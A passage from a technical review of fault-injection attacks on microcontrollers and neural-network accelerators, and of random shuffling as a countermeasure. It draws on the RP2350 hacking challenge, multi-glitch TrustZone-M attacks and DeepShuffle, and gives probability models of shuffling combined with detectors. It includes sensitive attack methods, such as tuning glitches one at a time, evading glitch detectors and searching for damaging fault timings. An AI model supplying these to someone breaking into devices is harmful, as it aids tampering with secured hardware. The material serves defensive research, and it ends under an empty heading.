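The argument for shuffling assumes that each additional fault makes an attack harder. Researchers have measured how much harder on commercial microcontrollers with protections against tampering. Their attacks targeted secure start-up, which makes a chip run only software with a valid signature, or the barrier between protected and ordinary memory. None targeted a neural network, but an attacker who defeats secure start-up can replace a classifier instead of injecting faults into it.

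### Four voltage glitches in one run

Saß, Mitev and Sadeghi (2023), in *Oops..! I Glitched It Again!*, attacked chips that use TrustZone-M, a feature of small ARM processors that keeps secrets in memory that ordinary programs cannot read. On two chips made by NXP, they had to defeat four protections during one start-up. One unit decides which memory is secure, and a second unit checks every access. NXP also stores two copies of the setting that turns on the second unit. If a glitch makes the processor skip writing one copy, the copies differ and the hardware detects the fault. Finally, the attackers had to keep the processor from leaving its secure mode when it started the ordinary program.

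The researchers' equipment fired a series of voltage glitches after one trigger signal. The table shows how often the glitches defeated the first protection, the first two, and so on, averaged over two runs of a million attempts each. The waiting times are based on the researchers' speed of a million attempts in a day and a half, or about eight per second.

| Protections defeated in the same run | Share of attempts | Average wait for one success |
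|---|---|---|
| First | 45.1% | 0.3 seconds |
| First two | 2.5% | 5 seconds |
| First three | 0.23% | 1 minute |
| All four | 0.0003% | 12 hours |

Saß and colleagues give a success rate of 0.0003 percent for all four in their text, but a rate ten times lower in their tables. Only the rate in the text fits their estimate of one success every half day.

Adding a second fault made success 18 times rarer, adding a third made it another 11 times rarer, and adding a fourth almost 800 times rarer again. Yet in a separate test, a single glitch skipped the fourth fault's pair of instructions in 24 percent of attempts. If the faults had been independent, all four would have succeeded in about 0.055 percent of attempts, nearly 200 times the measured rate. One likely reason for the gap, which the researchers describe, is that each glitch disturbs the chip and shifts the right moment for the next. Multiplying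 the success rates of single faults can therefore underestimate how many attempts an attacker needs to combine them.

Two chips from other manufacturers lack the duplicated setting, and three faults were enough to defeat them. The attack succeeded in 0.03 percent of attempts on one and 0.34 percent on the other.

Finding the right settings can take longer than the attack itself. Suppose each glitch has 1,000 plausible combinations of timing and length. Four glitches then have 1,000⁴ combinations, or a trillion, and each further glitch multiplies the number by 1,000. Saß and colleagues avoided this exponential growth by tuning the glitches one by one:

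1. Fire one glitch per run, vary its settings and note which protection it defeats.
2. Once every protection has a working setting, combine them in a single run.
3. Try small variations, because the earlier glitches affect the later ones.

In the example, the first step takes 1,000 settings in total, because one sweep can find the right moment for all four glitches. The third step adds a small search. In tests with two glitches, this method took 11 to 28 minutes, while a full search of all combinations took 8 to 21 hours. With four glitches, this method took between 3.5 and 14 hours. The full search found working settings within 24 hours in only one of four trials.

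The first step requires a chip that reveals which protection has failed. An attacker can program another chip of the same model to report this, then transfer the settings to the target. The settings work there only if the time between the vulnerable instructions stays the same, and a random order or random delays would change that time.

Saß and colleagues proposed random delays as a defence and calculated their effect, but did not test them. With a random delay of zero to nine clock cycles before each of two instructions, both glitches would hit in only 1 in 100 runs that would otherwise have succeeded. In a test program that imitated the duplicated setting, two glitches worked in 21 percent of attempts, which the delays would reduce to 0.2 percent. At eight attempts per second, the attacker would still succeed about once a minute. In the full attack, the same delays before all four instructions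 would lengthen the average wait from 12 hours to almost 14 years. Random delays therefore help much more when the attacker needs several precisely timed faults in one run.

### How quickly an injector can fire again

Voltage glitches suit this kind of attack because the equipment can fire several in quick succession. Electromagnetic injectors have to recharge between pulses, and Saß and colleagues considered them unsuitable for closely spaced faults. They put the price of a single-laser setup at around $100,000, and a setup with several lasers costs more.

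Using more glitches can also make an attack harder to detect, at least when the sensor does not measure continuously. Some chips have a brownout detector that measures the supply voltage at intervals and shuts the chip down if the voltage is too low. One long glitch triggered such a detector. Two shorter ones had a similar effect on the program without triggering it, but they succeeded less often.

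### The RP2350 hacking challenge

The RP2350 is a Raspberry Pi microcontroller that costs about a dollar. *Of Boot Vectors and Double Glitches*, by stacksmashing and nsr, describes it as one of the first generally available microcontrollers with active defences against fault injection. Four glitch detectors monitor the chip. A redundancy coprocessor checks that a program's steps run in the right order and that important values are valid. It can also add random delays to its own instructions.

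In August 2024 Raspberry Pi offered $10,000 to the first person who could extract a secret from the chip's permanent memory. Nobody succeeded within a month, so the company doubled the prize and extended the deadline to the end of the year. Raspberry Pi's *Security through transparency* describes four winning attacks and a fifth by Hextree, a team the company had hired to test the chip. One winner, the security firm IOActive, read the memory cells with an ion beam, while the other four attacks injected faults.

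| Attack | Faults | Why it got past the protections |
|---|---|---|
| Power cut to the permanent memory (Aedan Cullen) | 1 | The glitch detectors did not monitor this supply, and the memory's own check failed |
| Voltage glitch during a restart command (Marius Muench) | 1 | The detectors were less effective at a slow clock speed, and later code lacked the redundant checks |
| Laser pulse before a signature check (Kévin Courdesses) | 1 | The laser did not trigger the detectors |
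| Electromagnetic pulses while the chip locked its memory (Hextree) | 2 | The pulses affected only a small area and did not trigger the detectors |

The memory's own check was meant to catch power cuts. The chip read a known value just before the security settings and stopped if the value was wrong. When Cullen cut the power right after that read, the memory kept returning the known value in place of the settings. When read as security settings, that value allowed debugging to be turned on.

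The redundant checks failed in Muench's attack because they did not cover the whole path. The code that accepted the restart command was protected against faults, but the code that carried it out treated its inputs as already safe. Muench, Cullen and colleagues (2025) explain in *Security through Transparency* that the designers had calibrated the glitch detectors for the chip's normal clock speed, but this part of the program ran more slowly.

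Three of the four fault attacks needed only one fault, although the argument for shuffling would predict that the protections force attackers to inject more. The protections did take the attackers time, because they had to look for a weak place or a different injector. Muench described the work as a project of several months. Hextree needed two faults and could produce them fairly reliably with electromagnetic pulses. An injector's recovery time therefore does not always prevent a double fault, although it kept Hommes and colleagues from trying one against their randomized double computation.

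The attacks were also cheap. Keysight's *Security Highlight* (2025) estimates that Cullen's attack needed well under $1,000 of equipment and that Courdesses's home-built laser system cost less than €1,000. Keysight, which tests chips for manufacturers, also warns that someone could build a voltage attack into a small add-on chip costing less than $100.

### What the detectors and random delays achieved

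The glitch detectors worked much better against ordinary voltage glitches. IOActive tested them with a program that counted in a loop, and a glitch succeeded if it changed the count without triggering a detector. At the lowest of the four levels, with the detectors effectively off, almost 14 percent of glitches succeeded. The second level made no difference, and at the third the rate was still nearly 7 percent. At the highest level, it fell to about 0.00016 percent, or one in 625,000.

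That is a large improvement, but the equipment could make 30 attempts per second, so the wait still averaged less than six hours. IOActive had a modified circuit board and a reliable trigger, and the loop repeated the vulnerable instruction every few clock cycles. The firm estimates that a real attack could take several months if the software also used redundant instructions or random delays.

The RP2350's random delays range from 0 to 127 clock cycles, but Hextree found that an attacker can measure them through a side channel. Raspberry Pi's *Understanding RP2350's security features* (2025) advises against using the delays because in practice they can make it easier to time an attack. A delay that is visible in the chip's power use could give the attacker a new signal to trigger on. A shuffled network could have the same weakness if its random order leaks.

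Randomisation was more effective in a second challenge, which involved a different attack. Raspberry Pi asked participants to extract a cipher's key through a side channel, without injecting faults. According to Raspberry Pi's *RP2350 Hacking Challenge 2*, nobody had won after almost six months, so the company made the task easier by removing the random order of memory accesses. The cipher also split its secret values into random parts, so the result does not show how much the random order alone protected the key.

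After the first challenge, Raspberry Pi lowered its estimate of how effective the glitch detectors were. It also concluded that it had overestimated the cost of laser attacks and the difficulty of reliably injecting several faults when the timing is uncertain. The second overestimate is directly relevant to shuffling, which makes the timing of operations uncertain.

Raspberry Pi released a revised chip, A4, in July 2025. Its *RP2350 A4, RP2354, and a new Hacking Challenge* reports that A4 fixed the three weaknesses in the start-up program, added further defences there and changed the circuits around the permanent memory to stop Cullen's attack. A4 did not fix the weakness IOActive found in the memory cells. The company stopped making the old version, but owners of older chips cannot install the new start-up program because it is part of the chip's wiring. They can block Hextree's attack by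 disabling the USB loader, but they then lose firmware updates over USB.

### Alarms, retries and faults that last

An alarm on the RP2350 does little to stop an attacker from trying again. When a glitch detector triggers, the chip restarts. A failed check in the redundancy coprocessor halts the processors, which is a stronger response, but turning the power off and on presumably restores the chip.

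A slow restart helps the defender more. In *Experimental evaluation of two software countermeasures against fault attacks* (2014), each attempt took about a second because the researchers restarted the chip before each one. At that speed, 625,000 attempts would take a week instead of six hours. If the device made the attacker wait a minute after every failed attempt, the same number would take more than 14 months.

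A permanent lock would hinder an attacker much more. For every glitch that escaped the RP2350's detectors at the highest setting, probably thousands triggered them. An attacker limited to a few alarms would have almost no chance with this method. Shuffling would also become more useful, because a blind attacker's misses would use up those few alarms. But electrical noise could disable an honest owner's device, and a vandal could do so deliberately. The RP2350 records when a glitch alarm has caused a restart, so a product's software could count alarms and lock the device only after several.

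Locking does not protect a chip if the injected faults never trigger its glitch detectors. In *Shoot on (Core)Sight*, Plin (2026) attacked the revised A4 chip with its detectors at maximum sensitivity. Laser pulses changed two bits in the debug-control circuit, which let Plin read a secret from the permanent memory. The attack took as little as five seconds, after extensive preparation on the same chip with equipment worth about $250,000.

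The second fault took little extra effort here because the first one lasted. Plin could check the result after every pulse, keep firing until the first bit changed and then move on to the second. If a pulse undid the first change, Plin made that change again. Suppose each fault works once in 100 tries. Two faults that must occur in the same run then take 10,000 attempts on average, while two that last and can be checked separately take about 200.

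The same difference applies to neural networks. If an attack needs several transient faults in one inference, they must all succeed in the same run, so each additional fault can multiply the number of attempts needed. An attacker who flips bits in stored weights and can check each flip can make the flips one at a time.

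## Calculating how many faults shuffling demands

In the attacks on commercial chips, each extra fault made success rarer, even though the attackers knew where in the program every glitch had to land. Someone attacking a shuffled network doesn't know this and needs more faults to compensate. A simple probability model gives a rough estimate of how many. The result depends on how the device generates its random order and on what a single fault does.

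### Fisher–Yates shuffling

Software usually shuffles a list with the Fisher–Yates algorithm:

1. List the operations in their normal order.
2. Pick a random position in the list and swap its entry with the last entry, which is now final. The pick can be the last position itself, in which case nothing moves.
3. Repeat step 2 with the part of the list that is not yet final, until only one entry remains there.

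With four operations, numbered 0 to 3, a run could look like this:

| Random pick | List afterwards | Final entries |
|---|---|---|
| None yet | 0, 1, 2, 3 | None |
| Position 2 of 4 | 0, 3, 2, 1 | 1 |
| Position 1 of 3 | 2, 3, 0, 1 | 0, 1 |
| Position 2 of 2 | 2, 3, 0, 1 | All |

The device then runs operations 2, 3, 0 and 1, in that order. There are 4 × 3 × 2 = 24 equally likely series of picks, and each produces a different one of the 24 possible orders. Every operation therefore has a one in four chance of landing in any given slot, or place in the running order.

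Real devices may only come close to this. A random number generator typically produces numbers in a range such as 0 to 255. To pick one of ten positions, the program divides the number by ten and uses the remainder. The remainders 0 to 5 each come from 26 of the 256 numbers and the remainders 6 to 9 each come from 25, so the first six positions are slightly more likely. The division can also leak the order through a side channel.

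Veyrat-Charvillon, Medwed and colleagues (2012), in *Shuffling Against Side-Channel Attacks*, avoided the division by always picking from the whole list. For three operations, this gives 27 equally likely outcomes, which cannot be split evenly among the six possible orders, so some orders are more likely than others. They found that this bias shrinks quickly as the list grows.

### BlackJack's bin counters

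A hardware unit that used Fisher–Yates would need somewhere to keep the list. Ganesan and colleagues estimate that storage for the loops they wanted to support would have enlarged the chip by 61 percent. They could not put the list in ordinary memory either, because reading it would leak information. BlackJack therefore has no list and works out the next operation while the network runs:

1. Divide the operations into bins of consecutive numbers, and set a counter to the first number in each bin.
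2. Pick a bin at random, run the operation its counter points to and raise the counter by one.
3. If the chosen bin has no operations left, use the nearest bin that does.
4. Repeat until all the bins are empty.

With ten operations in two bins, the first bin holds operations 0 to 4 and the second holds 5 to 9. If the random picks are second, first, first, second, the device runs operations 5, 0, 1 and 6. The actual design has 16 bins, so each pick needs only four random bits and no division. A separate set of counters for each nested loop lets the design shuffle both the neurons in a layer and the weights within a neuron.

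The drawback of this saving is that operations in the same bin always run in ascending order, so operation 1 can never run before operation 0. *A Hardware-Friendly Shuffling Countermeasure Against Side-Channel Attacks for Kyber* (Xu, Wang and Tian, 2024) instead adapts Fisher–Yates itself to hardware. Kyber is a method for agreeing on secret keys that is meant to withstand quantum computers.

### The odds for a blind attacker

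Suppose a device computes the 128 neurons of a layer in random order, and an attacker needs to fault one particular neuron. One of the networks that Ganesan and colleagues evaluated has a hidden layer of this size. The attacker can tell when each time slot begins but not which neuron the device computes in it.

The following model is illustrative, and its results are calculations, not measurements. It makes three main assumptions:

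- Every order is equally likely.
- Each fault has the same chance of raising an alarm, independently of the others.
- Stray faults, which hit the wrong neurons, do not spoil the attack.

It also assumes that the attacker has ideal equipment, which can fire in any number of slots during one inference and always causes the intended fault.

A single fault has a 1/128 chance of hitting the right neuron. If the attacker injects one fault in each of m different slots, the chance that one of them hits is m/128, so the attacker needs 64 faults for a 50% chance.

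An attack that needs several neurons is much harder. Suppose the attacker must hit four given neurons in the same inference. The first is in one of the m chosen slots with probability m/128. If it is, the second is in one of the remaining chosen slots with probability (m − 1)/127, and so on. The probability of hitting all four is

m(m − 1)(m − 2)(m − 3) / (128 × 127 × 126 × 125)

An attacker who injects only four faults has one chance in 10,668,000 of succeeding. To have an even chance, the attacker needs to inject 108 faults, which means a fault in most of the slots.

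The attacker's odds improve just as quickly when more than one target would work. If a fault in any one of 16 neurons is enough, six faults hit at least one of them 56 percent of the time. The number of useful targets therefore matters as much as the number of operations. For most networks, nobody has published how many useful targets there are, because experimenters usually report the faults that worked best.

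Shuffling makes a single multiplication harder to hit than a neuron. The layer in the example has 768 inputs, so it performs 768 × 128 = 98,304 multiplications. If the device shuffles both loops uniformly, one fault hits a chosen multiplication with a probability of 1/98,304.

### Adding a detector

On a device that only shuffles, the attacker in this model can simply fire in all 128 slots and is certain to hit the target. A detector makes this risky. If it notices each fault with probability d, then m faults all escape with probability (1 − d)^m. The attacker succeeds without an alarm with probability

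(m/N)(1 − d)^m

where N is the number of operations. The first factor rises with every fault and the second falls. Going from m to m + 1 faults multiplies the first by (m + 1)/m and the second by 1 − d, so another fault helps only while (m + 1)(1 − d) is greater than m. With a detection rate of 5 percent, the two sides are equal at m = 19. The best choice is therefore 19 or 20 faults, which both give a success rate of about 5.6 percent. The 64 faults that gave even odds without a detector would now succeed unnoticed only 1.9 percent of the time.

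| Defences | Best number of faults in one run | Success without an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 100% |
| Shuffling only | 128 | 100% |
| Detector only | 1 | 95% |
| Shuffling and detector | 19 or 20 | 5.6% |

Shuffling alone gives no protection against this attacker, and a detector this weak gives little, but together they reduce the success rate by a factor of 17. Shuffling is therefore not a substitute for imperfect detection in this model, because it helps only when there is a detector.

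The same formula shows how good the detector has to be:

| Detection rate per fault | Success with the detector only | Best number of faults with shuffling | Success with both | Average attempts with both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 99.9% | 128 | 88% | 1.1 |
| 1% | 99% | 99 or 100 | 29% | 3.5 |
| 5% | 95% | 19 or 20 | 5.6% | 18 |
| 20% | 80% | 4 or 5 | 1.3% | 78 |
| 50% | 50% | 1 or 2 | 0.4% | 256 |

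In the middle of this range, the attacker's success rate against both defences is roughly 0.37/(N × d). Doubling either the number of shuffled operations or the detection rate therefore roughly halves this rate, and doubling both cuts it to about a quarter.

If the attack needs four given neurons, the best number of faults at a detection rate of 5 percent rises to 79 or 80. The chance of succeeding without an alarm then falls to 0.24 percent, compared with 81 percent for four well-aimed faults on an unshuffled device. With 16 acceptable targets, however, ten faults succeed unnoticed 45 percent of the time, so shuffling only halves the attacker's chances.

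### Repeated attempts

If alarms carry no penalty, an attack with a 5.6 percent success rate takes about 18 attempts on average. Saß and colleagues' equipment made about eight attempts per second, so this would take a little over two seconds. Even an attack on the single multiplication among 98,304 would take about 13,700 attempts, or half an hour. Shuffling therefore needs a penalty for alarms. Slow restarts and alarm limits, which help protect a chip against ordinary glitches, would help here too.

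If the device locks permanently at the first alarm, the attacker does better to inject one fault per run than to fire in bursts. With a detection rate of 5 percent, each run has a 0.74 percent chance of an unnoticed hit and a 5 percent chance of an alarm. If neither happens, the attacker tries again. The chance that a hit comes before an alarm is 0.74/(0.74 + 5), or about 13 percent, compared with 8 percent for bursts of 20 faults. Shuffling still makes a large difference, because on an unshuffled device the first fault would succeed 95 percent of the time.

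This strategy requires the attacker to present the same input repeatedly and recognise success. That is plausible for someone with a stolen device on a bench, but less so for someone at a payment terminal.

Attackers of cryptographic devices already accept a low chance of success per fault in exchange for faults that are easier to inject. Delvaux (2022), in *Roulette*, improved an attack on Kyber that originally required a laser to flip a specific bit. Delvaux used a cheap clock glitch to change a value at random and repeated this until the value happened to be the right one. Each try has about a one in 16 chance in two versions of Kyber. The attack needs tens or hundreds of thousands of faults instead of thousands, but injecting them typically takes only hours or days. Delvaux criticises theoretical papers on fault attacks for minimising the number of faults while ignoring the time and money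 that precise equipment requires.

### How the assumptions affect the result

The assumption that alarms are independent favours the defender most. A detector often misses every fault of one kind and detects most faults of another. On the RP2350, for example, Courdesses's laser pulses did not trigger the glitch detectors. Suppose a 5 percent detection rate means that the detector responds to the attacker's method in one case out of 20 and detects none of the faults in the other 19. All 128 faults then go undetected 95 percent of the time, and shuffling adds no protection.

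The same happens if the detector reacts only to faults that hit their target. The model is therefore a better fit for a sensor that reacts to each disturbance than for a check for wrong results.

Stray faults can also help the defender by ruining the attempt, a possibility the model leaves out. Single pulses during inference crashed the Neural Compute Stick in 19 percent of trials with two of the networks. If every stray fault had a 19 percent chance of crashing the device and ruining the attempt, the attacker would do best with four faults, and the success rate would fall from 5.6 to 1.4 percent.

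In practice, injected faults also often fail. The pulses that Hommes and colleagues aimed at a multiply-and-add instruction had the intended effect 13 percent of the time. At that rate, the 18 attempts would become about 137. Failed faults would multiply the attempts needed against an unshuffled device by the same factor, so they are not a reason to shuffle.

Cryptographers have studied a more general version of this problem. Dhooghe (2022) describes an attacker who can fault every value in a computation, each with a limited probability, and uses this model to evaluate several defences, including shuffling. Slides on this kind of analysis by COSIC, a cryptography research group, report that shuffling values gives some inputs no extra protection, and that no formal argument yet shows that shuffling is secure against fault attacks. The calculations above do not provide such an argument, because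 they cover only an attacker who follows one simple strategy.

### Why the number of orders is the wrong measure

Ganesan and colleagues measure the strength of shuffling by the number of possible orders. For N operations in a uniform shuffle this is N!, the product of all the whole numbers from 1 to N. With k bins of a operations each, it is

N! / (a!)^k

because the order within each bin is fixed. Ten operations in two bins have 10!/(5! × 5!) = 252 possible orders. That sounds like reasonable protection for ten operations. Yet operation 0 runs first whenever the device picks the first bin, which is half the time. In a uniform order it would run first only a tenth of the time.

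The 252 orders are not equally likely either. There is a 1/32 chance that the first five picks all fall on the first bin, which empties it and fixes the rest of the order. An order that alternates between the bins almost to the end has a chance of only 1/512.

The mismatch grows with the number of operations. For 128 operations, the next table compares the number of possible orders with the chance that operation 0 runs first. The random-start method keeps the usual order but begins at a random operation and wraps around at the end.

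| Method | Possible orders | Chance that operation 0 runs first |
|---|---|---|
| Random start | 128 | 1/128 |
| Two bins | 2.4 × 10³⁷ | 1/2 |
| 16 bins, as in BlackJack | 7.9 × 10¹⁴¹ | 1/16 |
| Fisher–Yates | 3.9 × 10²¹⁵ | 1/128 |

By Ganesan and colleagues' measure, an attacker would need 7.59 × 10²⁶ years to recover 128 weights shuffled in two bins. To fault operation 0, however, an attacker could inject a fault in the first slot and expect to hit it on the second try. Starting at a random operation gives only 128 possible orders, but it hides a single operation as well as a Fisher–Yates shuffle does.

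The weakness also affects the actual design with 16 bins. An attacker who knows how BlackJack works could choose a neuron that comes first in its bin and inject faults in the earliest slots. Each fault has a 15/16 chance of missing the neuron, so 11 faults give an even chance of hitting it, compared with 64 if the order were uniform. With a 5 percent detection rate, 13 faults would succeed without an alarm 29 percent of the time, instead of 5.6 percent. Neurons further back in a bin are harder to hit because more random picks come before them.

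One remedy would be to start each bin at a random point and wrap around within it. With eight operations per bin, operation 0 would then run first with probability 1/16 × 1/8 = 1/128. Ganesan and colleagues designed BlackJack to protect against attacks that use power measurements, and did not analyse when individual operations run.

A random start has a different weakness. It shifts all the operations together, so four faults with the right spacing hit four given operations with a probability of 1/128, compared with less than one in ten million for a uniform order. *Guarding Machine Learning Hardware Against Physical Side-Channel Attacks* (2021) uses a random start in a neural-network circuit to supplement another defence that already hides the values.

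Reusing an order also links faults. *Make Shuffling Great Again* shuffles one list per layer and uses it for every neuron's multiplications. Suppose a layer has 128 inputs and an attacker wants to disturb the multiplication by one particular input in four neurons. That multiplication is in the same slot each time, so four faults aimed at the same slot all succeed with probability 1/128. With a fresh order for each neuron, the probability would be (1/128)⁴, or about one in 268 million.

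### The same limits against side channels

The number of orders is also a poor measure of how well shuffling protects secrets from power measurements. Veyrat-Charvillon and colleagues studied the cipher AES, which repeatedly carries out 16 independent table look-ups. A full shuffle has 16! orders, about 21 trillion, and a random start has 16. If the order does not leak, the two protect equally well, because both give each look-up a 1/16 chance of being in any given slot.

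A random start and a full shuffle differ once the attacker can measure something about the order. With a random start, the attacker can combine weak information from all 16 slots and compare the 16 possible starting points. A full shuffle has too many possible orders to list, so the same information is less useful. When the researchers attacked a real 8-bit microcontroller, the version with a random start was as easy to break as one with no shuffling. Having many possible orders therefore helps against an attacker who can partly observe the order, and this should apply to fault attacks as well.

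Even against a full shuffle, an attacker can add up the power measurements from all the slots in which the secret operation might have happened, instead of trying every order. According to Veyrat-Charvillon and colleagues, spreading an operation over t slots weakens its correlation with the measurements by a factor of √t if the attacker adds up the slots, or t if the attacker looks at only one. The number of measurements needed grows roughly with the square of that factor. For a neuron with 64 weights, the attacker needs about 64 times as many measurements when adding up the slots and about 4,096 times as many when looking at one, whereas Ganesan and colleagues expect an increase of 90 orders of magnitude.

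Veyrat-Charvillon and colleagues conclude that shuffling can amplify noise already in the measurements but cannot create it. Similarly, shuffling amplifies the risk that a detector poses to a fault attacker.

### What reordering hides

These odds apply to an attacker who needs a particular neuron or weight. Shuffling does not hinder an attacker who can use any neuron in a layer, because an activation function, such as ReLU, still runs in every slot.

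In the *DeepLaser* simulations of such an attack, ten faults in a layer of 20 sigmoid neurons caused a wrong label about half the time. If each fault has a 5 percent chance of being detected, all ten go undetected about 60 percent of the time, so the attack would succeed unnoticed in about 30 percent of runs, with or without shuffling. More faults make detection more likely, but the attacker needs them because each neuron has little effect on the label, and shuffling does not increase the number needed.

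Ending a layer's loop early takes even less knowledge, because it skips nearly all the neurons whatever their order. The attacker needs only one fault, so the detector has only one chance to detect it.

Cryptographers have already tried shuffling against this kind of fault, and it failed. The target was a family of digital signatures that includes the standard Dilithium. These signatures have the form

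z = cs + y

where z and c are public, s is the secret key and y is a list of fresh random numbers that hides it. In 2016 Espitau and colleagues showed that an attacker can end the loop that fills y early, which leaves most of its entries at zero. They proposed shuffling the entries so that the attacker would not know where the zeros were.

Ulitzsch, Marzougui and colleagues got around shuffling in *Loop Aborts Strike Back* (2023). Wherever y is zero, z equals cs, which gives a correct equation for the secret key. The attacker writes this equation for every position, although some of the equations are wrong, then searches for the key that satisfies the most equations. On a 32-bit microcontroller running a shuffled version of Dilithium, five faulty signatures were enough to recover the key within minutes.

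A classifier's output does not provide equations like these, so the attack does not carry over directly. But the reason the shuffle failed also applies to classifiers. The damage depended on how many steps the fault removed, and the attacker did not need to know which ones.

A flipped bit in a stored weight also takes effect regardless of the order in which the operations run. For a single fault of this kind, the fraction m/N in the formula (m/N)(1 − d)^m becomes 1, so only the detector protects the classifier.

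| Fault | What the attacker needs to know | Does reordering hide it? |
|---|---|---|
| Disturbing one chosen neuron during a computation | Which slot it is in | Yes. In a uniform order of N neurons, one fault hits it once in N tries |
| Disturbing one chosen multiplication | Its slot in both loops | Yes, and better than a neuron if the device shuffles both loops afresh |
| Making argmax skip a chosen class | Which comparison involves that class | Yes, but only if the device also shuffles the classes |
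| Skipping an instruction in any ReLU | When some ReLU runs | No. Every slot in the layer contains one |
| Ending a layer's loop early | When the loop runs | No. Most of the layer is missing in any order |
| Flipping a bit in a stored weight | Its address in memory | No. Reordering changes only when the device uses the weight |

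## Experiments on shuffled neural networks

Few researchers have injected faults into a network that shuffles its operations. Most experiments on shuffled networks test whether an attacker can still steal the weights through a side channel. These experiments are relevant to fault attacks mainly because shuffling protects against faults only while the order stays secret.

### Random order in argmax

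Argmax runs extra instructions each time it updates the highest score so far, and these show up in the chip's power use. In the poster *Cracking the AI Nut*, Wu, Wu and colleagues used this to read a network's answer from a power trace. For example, if the last update comes at the eighth of ten scores, the network has recognised a 7. Shuffling the scores before argmax broke the link between the position of the update and the digit.

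In *Shuffled-ArgMax* (2026), the same group used the power pattern to time two voltage glitches in one run of an MNIST classifier on a 32-bit microcontroller. Malik and colleagues' single clock glitch could only make argmax skip a class, but this attack could make the classifier mistake a digit for any of the other nine. Attempts to force a chosen wrong class succeeded 56.92 percent of the time.

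The group's defence reduced that rate to 0 percent and added little to the running time of the whole network. The protected program compares the scores in random order, checks that the loop has run properly and verifies the decision a second time. The abstract does not give the number of trials, and it reports only one result for all three measures together, so it does not show how much the random order contributed.

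Suppose the device shuffles only its ten classes and the attacker always injects glitches at the same two moments. If only one of the glitches has to hit a particular class, that class is in the right position one time in ten, and the success rate would fall from 56.92 percent to roughly 5.7 percent. If the glitches have to hit two particular classes, in either order, there are 10 × 9/2 = 45 equally likely pairs, and the rate would fall to roughly 56.92/45 = 1.3 percent.

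If the true success rate were 1.3 percent, an experimenter would need about 240 attempts before zero successes would be surprising. With fewer attempts, a result of 0 percent would be compatible with shuffling alone.

The second verification might have been enough even without shuffling. The attack uses both glitches on one decision, so if the device repeats the whole decision, the second result should be correct and differ from the first. An attacker would then need four glitches. Saß and colleagues have injected four in one run, though all four rarely succeeded together.

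### Reordering weight transfers on a shared FPGA

In *DeepShuffle*, Luo, Rakin and colleagues ran a much larger test in which the attacker never touches the device. Cloud providers could let several customers use one FPGA at the same time. The customers' circuits are separate but share a power supply, so a circuit that suddenly draws a lot of power can cause a voltage glitch in its neighbours.

Deep-Dup, an attack published in 2021, uses such glitches while the victim's weights travel from external memory to the chip. The wrong weights stay in an on-chip buffer until the layer is finished, so one glitch affects every multiplication that uses them. The copy in external memory remains intact.

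The attacker doesn't need to know the network, only when it transfers weights, which a sensor circuit on the same FPGA can reveal. Deep-Dup finds the most damaging moments by trial and error:

1. Try glitches at several moments and record how much each one raises the network's loss.
2. Vary those moments and keep the variations that do more damage.
3. Add the best moment to the attack, then search for the next one.

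The search relies on each weight travelling at the same moment in every inference. DeepShuffle changes this by shuffling the channels of each layer, which are the separate feature maps that a convolutional layer receives and produces. Output channel o of such a layer is

y_o = b_o + Σ_c W_(o,c) ⋆ x_c

where x_c is input channel c, W_(o,c) is the small grid of weights connecting the two channels, and ⋆ stands for sliding that grid across the input. If one layer produces its channels in a new order, the next layer can use the same order for its own weights. The sum then has the same terms as before, and the label does not change. The device leaves the weights where they are in external memory and only changes the order in which it fetches them.

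Luo and colleagues ran the attack for up to 1,000 rounds against each shuffled network, which used a new order for every inference. The first two networks in the table sort images into ten classes, and the other three sort them into 1,000.

| Network | Accuracy before the attack | Accuracy without shuffling | Accuracy with shuffling |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-11 | 90.1% | 12.0% after 241 rounds | 72.8% after 1,000 rounds |
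| ResNet-20 | 90.8% | 11.8% after 68 rounds | 11.8% after 456 rounds |
| ResNet-18 | 69.5% | 0.2% after 213 rounds | 6.8% after 1,000 rounds |
| ResNet-50 | 75.8% | 0.5% after 374 rounds | 60.7% after 1,000 rounds |
| MobileNet-V2 | 71.1% | 0.1% after 2 rounds | 1.9% after 20 rounds |

Each round seems to add one fault, because the share of changed weights generally grows in step with the number of rounds. The experiment is therefore the most direct measurement so far of how many extra faults an attacker needs when the network is shuffled. The attacker needed 6.7 times as many faults for ResNet-20 and about ten times as many for MobileNet-V2, but for MobileNet-V2 that still meant only 20 faults. VGG-11 and ResNet-50 resisted the attack much better. Luo and colleagues also count ResNet-18 as a successful defence because its accuracy stayed above that of the unshuffled network, but that accuracy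 was only 6.8 percent, which is too low for the classifier to be useful.

Shuffling worked better against targeted misclassification away from a class. In VGG-11, 434 rounds without shuffling reduced accuracy on pictures of ships from 93.2 to 1.8 percent, while accuracy on ships was 95.0 percent after 1,000 rounds with shuffling. In ResNet-20, 1,000 rounds against the shuffled network reduced accuracy on ships to 69.8 percent and overall accuracy to 72.6 percent, so the faults still did damage but hardly affected ships more than other classes.

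### An attacker who knows about the shuffle

Luo and colleagues also tested an attacker who responds to the shuffling by searching more thoroughly. The next table shows how many rounds it took to reduce ResNet-20's accuracy to about the level of guessing. The last column gives the number of inferences the search needed on the shuffled network.

| Candidate moments per round | Rounds without shuffling | Rounds with shuffling | Inferences with shuffling |
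|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 68 | 456 | 1.2 million |
| 20 | 16 | 193 | 2.0 million |
| 100 | 11 | 112 | 5.7 million |
| 500 | 7 | 106 | 27.1 million |

A longer search reduced the number of faults from 456 to about 110, but searching beyond that hardly helped. Searching may help because DeepShuffle reorders channels only within a layer, so the attacker can still learn which layers are weak. The layers of ResNet-20 differ a great deal in this respect. When Luo and colleagues attacked the layers of the unshuffled network one at a time, about 30 rounds were enough for the two weakest, while the strongest withstood almost 400.

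The search also takes time. ResNet-18 needs half a second per inference on the test system, so 1,000 rounds against the shuffled network would take about a week, compared with about a day and a half for the 213 rounds that broke the unshuffled network. The attacker injects faults throughout the search, so fault detection could reveal the attack long before it is ready.

Luo and colleagues did not include a detector in their experiment. They acknowledge that an attacker can always inject more faults, but set this aside because more faults would make the attack less stealthy. The BlackJack argument relies on the same assumption. The experiment supports the claim that shuffling forces an attacker to use more faults, but it does not measure how much more often those faults would raise an alarm.

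Shuffling protects the network better when the device changes the order often. With 20 candidate moments per round, the attack on ResNet-20 took 16 rounds without shuffling, 73 when the order changed at every fifth inference, 93 when it changed at every second inference and 193 when it changed at every inference.

Shuffling at every inference added 2.4 to 2.8 percent to the running time of four ResNets. For ResNet-18, it added 12 milliseconds to a running time of 500. Luo and colleagues left faster hardware for later work, and the percentage could be much higher there. If the network ran ten times as fast but generating the shuffled order still took 12 milliseconds, the overhead would be 24 percent.

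### Moving the stored weights

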